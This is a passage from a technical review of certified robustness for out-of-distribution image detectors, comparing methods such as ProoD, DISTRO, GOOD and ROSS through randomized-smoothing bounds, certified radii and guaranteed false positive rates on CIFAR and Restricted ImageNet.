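The denoiser cannot improve the guarantee because the certificate covers only the discriminator. It can lower the guarantee by reducing the confidence on normal images, which may have happened in the retrained versions. The gains under attack fall from about 19 points with the released networks to 7 and 3 after retraining.

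Even these gains may be overstated. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. Their accuracy tests included a version of AutoAttack designed for random defences, but for outliers they reused attack settings that Meinke and colleagues had developed for networks without randomness. An attack that averaged its gradient over many noisy copies of the input might narrow the gap between DISTRO and ProoD.

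Franco and colleagues also criticise ProoD for relying on an external set of outliers and for scaling poorly, since interval bounds loosen in larger networks. The criticism about outliers is fair, and Meinke and colleagues list it as a limitation themselves. The scaling problem applies only to the discriminator, which was small enough to train on Restricted ImageNet without a loss of accuracy.

Few others have continued in this direction. A 2024 survey by Karunanayake and colleagues found that research on robust detection had mostly produced empirical defences, with limited work on provable guarantees. Later work has tended to offer a different kind of guarantee. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) also adds a separate component to a classifier, a statistical test called SPADE. The test measures the distance from an input's internal features to those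 of the nearest training example, and the classifier abstains if that distance is extreme relative to the training data. This gives a probabilistic reason to reject an input, whereas ProoD's certificate bounds the score of every image in a ball.

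## Guarantees from adding random noise

Interval arithmetic follows a perturbation through every layer, which is why ProoD's certified part has to be a small network. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the outputs. A small change to the image can change this average only by a limited amount, whatever the network's size or design. However, the guarantee applies only to the average, not to the network's output on the image without noise.

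### How far an averaged score can rise

Let $S(x)$ be a score between 0 and 1, such as the confidence. Its smoothed version is

$$\bar S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. If $\sigma$ is 0.12, the standard deviation is about 31 brightness levels, so the noise is plainly visible.

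An attacker who changes the image by an $l_2$ length of $r$ moves the centre of this noise cloud by $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so their averages are similar. In the worst case, the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the attacker moves straight toward the ones. If the smoothed score starts at $p$, a share $p$ of the cloud is already on the high side, and the move increases that share to the right-hand side of

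$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert_2 \le r} \bar S(x+u) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad p = \bar S(x).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result for votes, where $p$ is the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to a class. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved a version for any score between 0 and 1. This limit is the best possible from $p$ alone, because the score with the flat boundary reaches it.

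Suppose an outlier has a smoothed confidence of 0.2, the detector accepts inputs at 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 0.12. The limit reaches the threshold at

$$r = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \Phi^{-1}(0.2)\big) = 0.12 \times 0.84 \approx 0.10.$$

No change with an $l_2$ length below 0.10 can make the detector accept this outlier. Above 0.10, the limit rises quickly, reaching 80% at $r = 0.20$. The random noise typically has a length of 6.7 in a CIFAR image, about 66 times the certified radius.

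Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if $p$ stayed the same, but stronger noise also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0, even though they had trained the underlying networks on noisy images. In a detector, stronger noise can also lower the scores of normal images, which forces the threshold down.

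*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) avoids some of the looseness by adapting the limit to scores with any known range. With ten classes, confidence is never below 0.1, and using this fact raises the radius in the example from 0.10 to 0.13.

They also proved a tighter limit that uses the distribution of the noisy scores as well as their average. If only 1% of the noisy copies score 0.3 or more, the worst case is that those copies score 1 and all the others score just under 0.3. The smoothed score then cannot exceed

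$$0.3 + 0.7\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.01) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which reaches 0.5 only at $r = 0.21$. A consistent score thus earns a much larger radius than an erratic one with the same average. Kumar and colleagues tested only the corresponding lower limit, which stops an attacker from reducing the confidence in a correct prediction. An outlier needs the upper limit, which they proved but did not evaluate.

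### Sampling error and computation

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so in practice it is an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. The certificate then holds only with high probability, and the estimate needs a safety margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the true average exceeds the average of $n$ scores by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1000)/(2n)}$ at most 0.1% of the time. For an outlier whose sampled average is 0.2, the first example becomes:

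| Noisy copies | Upper limit on the smoothed confidence | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 0.219 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.386 | 0.035 |
| 25 | 0.572 | none |

Cohen and colleagues certified each image using 100,000 noisy copies, which took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds for ImageNet with a 50-layer network. Prediction is faster than certification, and a smoothed ImageNet classifier needed 0.15 seconds to classify an image from 100 copies. Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through a network.

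The amount of computation required is still a problem. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certification typically takes tens of thousands of passes per input. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the output probabilities, which reduces computation by nearly a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

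*Position* stresses that the certificate covers only the smoothed model. An operator who certifies the smoothed confidence but compares the network's ordinary confidence with the threshold has no guarantee. Even a detector that uses the average can fail at the edge of the certified ball, where the true smoothed score may be just below the threshold. An estimate from a few noisy copies will then land above the threshold almost half the time. Certifying a limit somewhat below the threshold would leave room for this error.

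### Medians for unbounded scores

The energy score and many other detector scores have no fixed range, and a few extreme values can dominate their average. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had the same problem with the coordinates of boxes drawn around objects in photographs. In *Detection as Regression*, they replaced the average with the median, or more generally any percentile.

To see how this works, pick any number $t$ and consider the share of noisy copies that score below $t$. That share is itself an average of zeros and ones, so the limit for averages applies to it. For the median, this gives

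$$\mathrm{med}(x+u) \;\le\; \text{the } \Phi(r/\sigma) \text{ quantile of the noisy scores at } x, \qquad \lVert u\rVert_2 \le r.$$

With $\sigma = 0.12$ and $r = 0.10$, $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ is 0.80. If 80% of the noisy copies of an outlier have a score of at most 4, no change of length 0.10 can raise the median above 4. The limit for averages can be much looser. If the scores average 3 but can lie anywhere between 0 and 50, the certified limit on the average is 11.8, and if the range is infinite, there is no limit.

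### Smoothed Dirichlet models

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, applied smoothing to the decision to accept or reject an input. They studied Dirichlet models, which predict a distribution over possible class probabilities. The more concentrated this distribution is, the more evidence the model has for its prediction, so a spread-out distribution should indicate an outlier.

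Without smoothing, these models are easy to attack. One of them, PostNet, estimates the density of the normal data around an input's features. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as outliers, attacks on the outliers with an $l_2$ radius of 0.2 lowered its area under the precision–recall curve from 81.8% to 40.7%.

To compute the certificates, Kopetzki and colleagues fixed a threshold for each model and decided whether an input was normal by a vote over the model's decisions on its noisy copies. The table gives the share of images with a certified correct decision and the mean certified radius. PriorNet, unlike PostNet, was trained on outliers.

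| Model and training | $\sigma$ | Normal images: share, radius | Outliers: share, radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 83.2%, 0.26 | 3.7%, 0.10 |
| PriorNet, ordinary | 0.5 | 100.0%, 1.47 | 0.0%, none |
| PostNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 23.6%, 0.17 | 99.3%, 0.23 |
| PostNet, ordinary | 0.5 | 0.0%, none | 100.0%, 1.37 |
| PostNet, with noisy images | 0.1 | 63.3%, 0.26 | 93.4%, 0.26 |

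In the fourth row, PostNet rejects every image, both outliers and normal images. The certified radius of these rejections is large for outliers and averages 1.30 for normal images. A detector that rejects everything is perfectly robust around outliers, so a certified share for outliers means little without the matching figure for normal images.

Kopetzki and colleagues tested four models with three noise levels and four kinds of training. PostNet trained on noisy images (last row) has the highest average of the two shares, 78.4%. A detector that always gives the same answer would get 50%. Adversarial training did not consistently help and often made the models certify more wrong decisions. Meinke and colleagues report that these models have much lower AUC than the best detectors, even without an attack.

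*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to network traffic rather than images, and certifies a detector of malicious traffic at $l_2$ radii of 0.05 and 0.15. Its threat model allows each controllable feature to change by 0.05. Together these changes can reach an $l_2$ distance of 0.19 to 0.26, so the certificates don't cover every attack the threat model allows.

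### DISTRO's denoiser

An ordinary network does poorly on noisy images, so smoothing it usually gives weak certificates. One remedy is to put a denoiser in front of the network. The proof still holds because it does not depend on how the score is computed from the noisy image.

Franco and colleagues used this idea to build DISTRO, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier. DISTRO selects the denoising strength that matches $\sigma$ and scales the noisy image's pixel values down slightly to fit the denoiser's training data. It denoises only once because further steps would let the denoiser add details that were not in the original image, and those details would in effect determine what the picture shows.

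The denoiser greatly improves smoothed classification. On CIFAR-10, Franco and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 82.8% for DISTRO and 33.9% for ProoD with $\sigma = 0.12$, and 65.6% and 13.5% with $\sigma = 0.25$. The discriminator contributes little here, since a denoiser in front of a network with outlier exposure reached 82.3% and 64.6%. These figures count any radius above zero, so they measure the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, not its accuracy against an attack of a particular size.

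### What DISTRO's $l_2$ certificate measures

DISTRO inherits ProoD's interval certificate for the $l_\infty$ ball. Franco and colleagues add a second certificate for the $l_2$ ball, which they present as a way to certify any detector without special training. If the smoothed confidence $p$ is above 1/2, their theorem says that

$$\max_k \bar p_k(x+u) \;\le\; p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad \text{for } \lVert u\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

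where $\bar p_k$ is the smoothed probability of class $k$. The proof uses a simple result that also appears in the paper by Salman and colleagues. A smoothed score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\sigma$ per unit of $l_2$ length, and the theorem multiplies this rate by the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

That radius comes from classification, where a class with more than half of the total probability is certain to be the predicted class. This condition is unsuitable for outlier detection, because a well-detected outlier has low confidence and therefore gets no certificate. The table shows the results for $\sigma = 0.12$.

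| Smoothed confidence | Radius | DISTRO's limit | Standard limit at the same radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | none | none |
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.66 | 0.049 | 99% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 192% | 99.5% |

The limit is informative only for $p$ between 0.5 and about 0.66, where the radius is at most about 0.05. For larger $p$, the limit exceeds 100%. The condition $p > 1/2$ is also unnecessary, because the rate limit holds for every $p$ and every radius. For an outlier at 0.2 with a threshold of 0.5, it would certify a radius of 0.045, while the standard limit certifies 0.10.

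Franco and colleagues instead give every image without a certificate a score of 0. For an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 0.4, zero can't be an upper limit on the confidence, since the unaltered image already scores higher. The rule gives every detected outlier the best possible score, no matter how easily an attacker could raise its confidence. Normal images with a smoothed confidence of at most 1/2 also get 0, which counts against the detector.

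A deeper problem is that the resulting $l_2$ "guaranteed AUC" does not depend on the attack radius. A genuine guaranteed AUC compares each normal image's actual score with the upper limit on the outlier's score. Here, both normal images and outliers get the value $p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which increases with $p$ and so ranks images in the same order as $p$. The guaranteed AUC is therefore the AUC of the smoothed confidence on unaltered images, with all values up to 1/2 merged into one.

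Suppose a normal image has a smoothed confidence of 0.9 and an outlier has 0.6. Their values are 1.92 and 0.80, so the pair counts as a guaranteed success. But if an attacker may alter the outlier by a length of 0.15, the standard limit on its confidence rises to 0.93, which is above the normal image's 0.9, so success is not guaranteed at that radius.

For CIFAR-10, the reported $l_2$ guaranteed AUC, averaged over the outlier collections, is 89.0% for DISTRO, 52.4% for ProoD and 48.9% for a plain network. These figures show that the denoiser preserves most of the separation between normal images and outliers under heavy random noise, but they do not bound what an attacker can do.

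ATOM's results show why it is risky to read too much into guaranteed AUC. Its $l_2$ guaranteed AUC is the highest, at 97.2%, but its certified accuracy is 0% because slight noise makes it assign normal images to its outlier class. A retrained version of ATOM is reported to have an $l_\infty$ guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an adversarial AUC of 62.8% at the same radius. A guarantee cannot exceed the result of an actual attack, so at least one of these two figures must be wrong.

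The problem also affects the headline result, an average improvement over ProoD of about 13 points on CIFAR-10. Three of the 13 measures in that average come from the $l_2$ certificate, and they account for 7.3 of the 13 points. Almost all the rest comes from better results under $l_\infty$ attacks, and DISTRO's randomness may have weakened those attacks.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original, holds only with high probability, and needs many noisy copies of each image (they used 10,000). They also say that the $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ guarantees are not directly comparable, because the $l_2$ guarantee covers both normal images and outliers and accepts any radius above zero.

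They suggest requiring a minimum $l_2$ radius large enough to contain the $l_\infty$ ball. For a CIFAR image and an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01, this minimum is 0.55. But with $\sigma = 0.12$ and 10,000 copies, sampling can certify a radius of at most about 0.38, even if every copy is assigned the same class, so all images would get a score of 0. A sound version would fix a radius, apply the standard limit to each outlier and compare the result with the unchanged smoothed scores of the normal images.

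### Networks with a built-in rate limit

Smoothing works because it limits how fast a score can change. Vood relies on a similar limit, the Lipschitz constant $L$, but has to estimate it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to have a known constant, notes that nearly every standard network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. If the network's design fixes the constant in advance, one pass through the network is enough for a certificate, with no noisy copies or sampling error.

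*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to detection. It trains a network with $L = 1$ to estimate how far an input lies inside or outside the region of normal data. If the detector accepts inputs with a score of at least 0 and an outlier scores −0.5, an attacker must change the outlier by an $l_2$ distance of at least 0.5 to get it accepted. Outliers further from the boundary need larger changes, so only those that already look nearly normal are easy to disguise. The outputs of a conventional network trained on the same task don't correspond to distance in this way, and they quickly grew beyond 1,000.

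The drawback is that the limit applies everywhere, including between normal images and nearby outliers, where a good detector's score must change quickly. Computing a constant for an ordinary network after training avoids this restriction, but Cohen and colleagues point out that such constants tend to give very loose limits for expressive networks.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses Lipschitz constants to detect inputs that someone has altered to fool a classifier. This task is related to recognising inputs that belong to no class, but different from it. The method relies on the fact that an $l_2$ change cannot alter the predicted class if it is shorter than the gap between the two highest outputs divided by $\sqrt{2}L$, where $L$ is the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

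### ROSS and the stability of noisy scores

ROSS, the detector by Stoica and colleagues, uses median smoothing as an empirical defence. It adds noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to 25 copies of an input and computes two numbers from their scores, the median $m$ and the median distance $v$ of the scores from $m$. The second number measures instability, which Stoica and colleagues expect to be higher for outliers. The final score is

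$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(s_{95},\, m) + \max(0,\, m - s_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{v}\Big),$$

where 95% of held-out normal images have a median above $s_{95}$, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. An input with a median below $s_{95}$ keeps that median as its score. Above $s_{95}$, stable inputs get a bonus. If $s_{95}$ is 0.6 and two inputs both have a median of 0.8, the score is 1.8 for the one with $v = 0.01$ and 0.9 for the one with $v = 0.1$. The restriction to high medians matters because some outliers get scores that are low but very stable.

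ROSS works with an already trained network and any underlying score. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for plain confidence and for fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. PRO, an earlier method, uses a few gradient steps to lower each input's score before using it.

| Detector | Outliers attacked: 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | Normal images attacked: 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
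|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 57.8%, 25.1%, 3.8% | 68.4%, 48.7%, 27.9% |
| Confidence with ROSS | 77.7%, 70.0%, 52.7% | 77.7%, 69.7%, 52.3% |
| fDBD | 69.5%, 43.5%, 17.9% | 76.2%, 58.9%, 35.5% |
| fDBD with PRO | 74.9%, 47.6%, 19.6% | 82.7%, 72.4%, 54.1% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0%, 74.6%, 58.8% | 81.0%, 74.3%, 59.1% |

PRO helps mainly when the attacker lowers the scores of normal images, while ROSS performs about equally well against that attack and against one that raises the scores of outliers. ROSS still performs poorly at an attack size of 8/255. With fDBD as the underlying score, it accepted 82% of attacked outliers at the threshold that keeps 95% of normal images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUC was 44.7% for attacked outliers and 42.6% for attacked normal images, both worse than guessing.

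The noise level determines the trade-off between clean and attacked performance. With GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, ROSS had a clean AUC of 91.2% at $\sigma = 0.025$, 84.7% at 0.1 and 58.8% at 0.25. When the outliers were attacked at 8/255, the AUC at these noise levels was 18.9%, 54.3% and 50.5%.

The instability bonus has a less clear effect. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it raised the AUC with GEN from 83.7% for the median alone to 84.7%, but lowered the AUC with fDBD from 86.8% to 86.6%. Under the formula, an input's final score reaches $s_{95}$ exactly when its median does, so the bonus changes no decision at a threshold of $s_{95}$ and can help only at higher thresholds.

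The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS itself. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly at 4/255, averaging gradients over the random noise. This attack was weaker than the standard one, leaving the AUC about 3 points higher. They also report that attacks without gradients could not reliably lower ROSS's performance at radii up to 8/255.

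This is only partly reassuring. Salman and colleagues found that an attack on a smoothed classifier did worse than an attack on the underlying network when it used one noisy copy per step, but it became stronger as they averaged more copies, up to about 128. The direct attack on ROSS used only five noisy copies, so an attack that averages many more might do better. The median also passes on the gradient of only one or two copies at a time, which an attacker could avoid by raising the average score instead.

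ROSS is fast because it uses so few copies. On one consumer graphics card, it took 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for plain confidence. Stoica and colleagues report no certified radius, but median smoothing could provide one. With 25 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$, there is a 99.9% probability that the highest of the 25 scores is an upper limit on the median for all changes up to an $l_2$ length of 0.07. If that highest score is below $s_{95}$, the bonus never applies within this range of changes, so the limit also holds for the final ROSS score.

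Such a certificate would be far too small for the attacks in the table. Even at 2/255, an attacker can change a CIFAR image by an $l_2$ distance of 0.43. Certifying that radius with the same noise would take about a million copies per image, and all of them would have to score below the threshold.

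## How large the certified regions are and what they are worth at a fixed threshold

Existing certificates on CIFAR images have two problems, either of which can make a certificate of little use. Their balls are tiny, and their upper bounds on the score lie above the threshold at which the detector accepts inputs.

### The radii on one scale

The $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ balls have different shapes, so comparing their radii requires a common case. The simplest is a change of the same size to every colour value. If each of $d$ values changes by $\delta$, the change has an $l_\infty$ size of $\delta$ and an $l_2$ size of $\delta\sqrt{d}$. An $l_2$ radius $r$ therefore allows every value to change by at most

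$$\delta = \frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{or } \frac{255\,r}{\sqrt{d}} \text{ brightness levels.}$$

For a CIFAR image, $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.4, so the $l_2$ radius of 0.10 from the earlier smoothing example covers a change of only 0.46 levels in every value. An $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01 covers 2.55 levels. The table applies the same conversion to the main certificates.

| Method and year | Images | Norm and radius | Change allowed in every value, in levels |
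|---|---|---|---|
| CCU, 2019 | CIFAR-10 and others | Ellipsoid, size varies | No useful equivalent |
| GOOD, 2020 | MNIST | $l_\infty$, 0.3 | 76.5 |
| GOOD, 2020 | SVHN | $l_\infty$, 0.03 | 7.7 |
| GOOD, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | $l_\infty$, 0.01 | 2.6 |
| Smoothed PostNet, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | $l_2$, mean of 0.26 around outliers | 1.2 |
| Dual method of Berrada and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | $l_\infty$, 0.001 | 0.3 |
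| ProoD, 2021 | CIFAR and Restricted ImageNet | $l_\infty$, 0.01 | 2.6 |
| DISTRO, 2023 | CIFAR | $l_\infty$, 0.01 (from ProoD) | 2.6 |
| DISTRO, 2023 | CIFAR | $l_2$, any radius above zero | No fixed value |
| AD-CERT, 2026 (normal images only) | CIFAR-10 | $l_\infty$, 2/255 and 8/255 | 2 and 8 |

An $l_2$ radius of 0.10 allows an attacker to move a single value by 25.5 levels, so the last column understates what the ball covers when the change is concentrated.

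Standard image files store pixel values as whole-number levels, so an attacker limited to an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01 can raise or lower each value by at most two levels. Within an $l_2$ radius of 0.10, the attacker can change up to 650 of a CIFAR image's 3072 values by one level each. The $l_\infty$ limit leaves five options per value, so a certificate for one image covers about $10^{2147}$ different files, too many to test one by one.

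The conversion depends on the size of the image. The Restricted ImageNet photographs have $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, so an $l_2$ perturbation of 0.10 spread evenly over them changes each one by only 0.07 of a level. An $l_2$ ball would need a radius of 3.88 to contain the $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01, compared with 0.55 for CIFAR.

Certified radii have not grown much. AD-CERT (2026) certifies normal CIFAR-10 images at the same two radii as the interval-trained classifiers of 2018, but with better accuracy. The 2026 certificates for network traffic are measured in traffic features, so they cannot be converted to brightness levels.

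### Noise, compression and changes of subject

Everyday changes to a picture often exceed these radii. If a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one level to a CIFAR-sized image, about 1.2% of the values, or 38 per image, change by more than two levels after rounding. A single such change puts the picture outside the $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01. With a standard deviation of half a level, 99.8% of the noisy pictures stay inside that ball. The one-level noise has an $l_2$ norm of about 0.22, more than twice the radius of 0.10.

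Engineers usually state compression error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 40 decibels, which is good quality for a compressed photograph, corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 2.55 levels. The typical error equals the $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01, so the error in many values will exceed it. The $l_2$ distance is 0.55 for a CIFAR image.

The certificate does not apply to a picture outside the ball, but the detector's score for that picture will not necessarily rise, because random noise and compression are much less likely to raise it than a deliberate attack is.

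Changing a picture's subject moves it much further than any CIFAR radius in the table. Even making the whole picture ten levels brighter, which leaves its subject the same, exceeds all of those radii, moving it by 0.039 in $l_\infty$ and 2.2 in $l_2$. A photograph of something else would fall inside the $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01 only if it matched the original to within two levels at all 3072 values. This hardly ever happens except with near-duplicates, so a ball of this size around a true outlier should contain only outliers.

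### How a moderate AUC can hide a useless threshold

The guaranteed AUC compares each outlier's certified limit with all the normal scores. A deployed detector compares that limit with a single threshold, which must be low enough to accept nearly all normal inputs. The lowest-scoring normal inputs therefore determine the result.

Suppose twenty normal images have scores of 0.50 (one image), 0.85 (ten) and 0.95 (nine). Five outliers each score 0.20, with a certified upper limit of 0.90 under attack. The clean AUC is 100%, but the guaranteed AUC is 45% because only nine of the twenty normal images score above 0.90. To accept 95% of normal images, the threshold must be 0.85. Every outlier's limit exceeds that, so the guaranteed false positive rate is 100%, although the clean rate is zero. A threshold above 0.90 would guarantee that all five outliers are rejected, but it would also reject eleven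 of the normal images.

A guaranteed AUC is the average, over all outliers, of the share of normal images that score above the outlier's certified limit. ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 46.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 means that a threshold set just above an outlier's certified limit would, on average, keep only 46.1% of normal images.

A general inequality connects the two measures. At the usual threshold, 5% of normal inputs score below it. If a share $F$ of outliers have limits at or above the threshold, every pair made from these two groups counts against the AUC, so

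$$1 - \text{AUC} \;\ge\; 0.05\,F, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad F \;\le\; 20\,(1-\text{AUC}).$$

The inequality gives a useful bound on the false positive rate at the threshold only when the guaranteed AUC exceeds 95%. Below that, the detector could still accept every attacked outlier. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the in-distribution data, GOOD100 has a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% for house numbers, which implies a guaranteed false positive rate of at most 38%, and 98.9% for classrooms, which implies at most 22%. For MNIST digits against greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, the guaranteed AUC of 99.4% implies at most 12%.

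Those are real guarantees for a deployed detector, at radii of 0.03 and 0.3, but only on tasks where the outliers look nothing like the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the guaranteed AUC for photographs is below 95% in all the tests by Meinke and colleagues. The highest is 94.1%, for ProoD's discriminator used alone on cropped LSUN images, and most are below 75%.

### Guaranteed false positive rates

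Meinke and colleagues computed the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate for ProoD and for its discriminator alone. The table gives the clean rates and the rates guaranteed within a radius of 0.01. Lower rates are better.

| Normal data | Test outliers | ProoD: clean, guaranteed | Discriminator alone: clean, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0%, 99.9% | 83.9%, 87.5% |
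| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1%, 100.0% | 76.9%, 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN Classroom | 0.0%, 100.0% | 76.7%, 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 82.2%, 100.0% | 95.9%, 97.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 18.5%, 100.0% | 59.2%, 65.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | FGVC Aircraft | 0.5%, 100.0% | 51.0%, 67.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Stanford Cars | 0.0%, 100.0% | 51.7%, 63.7% |

ProoD's guarantee is nearly useless at this threshold. Attacks made ProoD accept 99.7% of the CIFAR-100 images, 98.7% of the classrooms and all of the house numbers, so loose bounds don't explain the failure. Outlier exposure, which has no certificate, did about as well, accepting 99.0% to 100% under attack. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method gives useful bounds on this rate, which is true of the tasks they tested.

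Much of the problem comes from the bias shift that gives ProoD its good clean performance. With ten classes and a confidence threshold of 0.60, ProoD's certified limit stays below the threshold only if $q$ stays below 0.556 throughout the ball. The shift of 3 multiplies the odds by 20, so the discriminator's estimate before the shift must stay below 5.9%. With CIFAR-100's hundred classes and larger shift of 5, that estimate must stay below 1% at the same threshold.

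The discriminator alone has no such shift, and it provably rejects 15.1% of attacked house numbers and 32.2% of attacked aircraft. But it also accepts 76.9% of unaltered house numbers, compared with 9.1% for ProoD. The discriminator is therefore the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 82% of the house numbers or about 61% of the aircraft. Judged by AUC, ProoD overtook outlier exposure once attackers altered about 3% of the outliers, but at this threshold it provably rejects almost none of the altered ones.

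An operator could also accept an input only if it passes both tests. With both thresholds set at 95%, the system would reject at most 10% of normal images. It would accept at most 0.5% of unaltered aircraft and at most 67.8% of attacked ones, since an accepted image must pass both detectors. These bounds follow from the published rates, and combining the tests needs no new training. Whether stopping about a third of attacked aircraft justifies up to twice as many false alarms depends on the application.

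### Two different figures for GOOD80

For GOOD80 on CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues report a guaranteed false positive rate of 100% on each of their four main outlier collections. In the DISTRO paper, Franco and colleagues report an average of 72.45% at the same radius.

The 72.45% and the 100% come from different networks and different test collections. Franco and colleagues tested the original network, whose training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, while the 100% belongs to the version that Meinke and colleagues retrained with OpenImages. Two of the eight collections in Franco and colleagues' average are Gaussian and uniform noise, on which the original network has guaranteed AUCs of 95.5% and 95.3%. If that network provably rejected all the noise images, an average of 72.45% would mean a rate of 96.6% on the other six collections. The noise collections could therefore explain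 most of the difference between the two figures, and the guarantee for real pictures could be almost as weak as before.

The retrained network has a guaranteed AUC of 70.6% for classrooms, yet at the fixed threshold the proof does not guarantee that even one classroom image will be rejected. This is probably because GOOD gives some normal images a confidence close to the minimum of 10%. If about 5% of normal images score that low, the threshold must be equally low, and even a certified limit of 15% is too high to guarantee rejection.

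The attacks were much less successful than the guarantee allows. They got this network to accept 24.7% of the classrooms, 48.8% of the house numbers and 84.8% of the CIFAR-100 images. The true rate for classrooms could be anywhere from 24.7% to 100%, so a tighter proof might improve GOOD's guarantee much more than ProoD's.

In Franco and colleagues' comparison, the released ACET network and DISTRO have the lowest average rates under attack at 0.01 (32.2% and 34.6%), followed by the original GOOD80 (47.6%) and ProoD (86.5%). Neither of the two lowest rates is backed by a proof, because ACET has no certificate and DISTRO's guaranteed $l_\infty$ rate is 100%.

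### Beyond the trained radius

A network trained for one radius can also be certified at another, since interval arithmetic works for any starting box. Meinke and colleagues evaluated the same ProoD networks at 8/255, about three times the radius used in training.

| Normal data | Test outliers | Guaranteed AUC at 0.01 | Guaranteed AUC at 8/255 | Adversarial AUC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
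| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 53.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN Classroom | 58.3% | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 57.5% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | FGVC Aircraft | 67.4% | 57.0% | 59.4% |

The guarantees weaken only gradually as the radius grows beyond 0.01. Training probably makes the discriminator flat around outliers, and there is no reason for that flatness to end exactly at 0.01. The retrained GOOD80 behaves similarly, and its guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 images falls from 47.1% to 37.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already noticed that GOOD's guarantees extend surprisingly well to larger radii.

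Adversarial training transferred less well. The retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100 had an adversarial AUC of 50.3% on CIFAR-10 images at 0.01, but only 10.4% at 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, ATOM and ACET both scored 1.5% or lower on CIFAR-100 images and house numbers.

ProoD's guarantees are still of limited use even though they weaken slowly as the perturbation ball grows, because they are weak to begin with. A larger ball can only raise the guaranteed false positive rate, so ProoD's guaranteed rate on CIFAR-10 remains between 99.9% and 100% at a radius of 8/255.

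Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that certified defences cannot compete with adversarial training at this radius because they do not optimise the network for adversarial examples alone. They give no measurements of GOOD or ProoD to support this claim. However, their detector, ATD, has a far higher adversarial AUC than ProoD, and AutoAttack lowered that figure only from 86.2% to 86.1%, which makes a large overestimate less likely.

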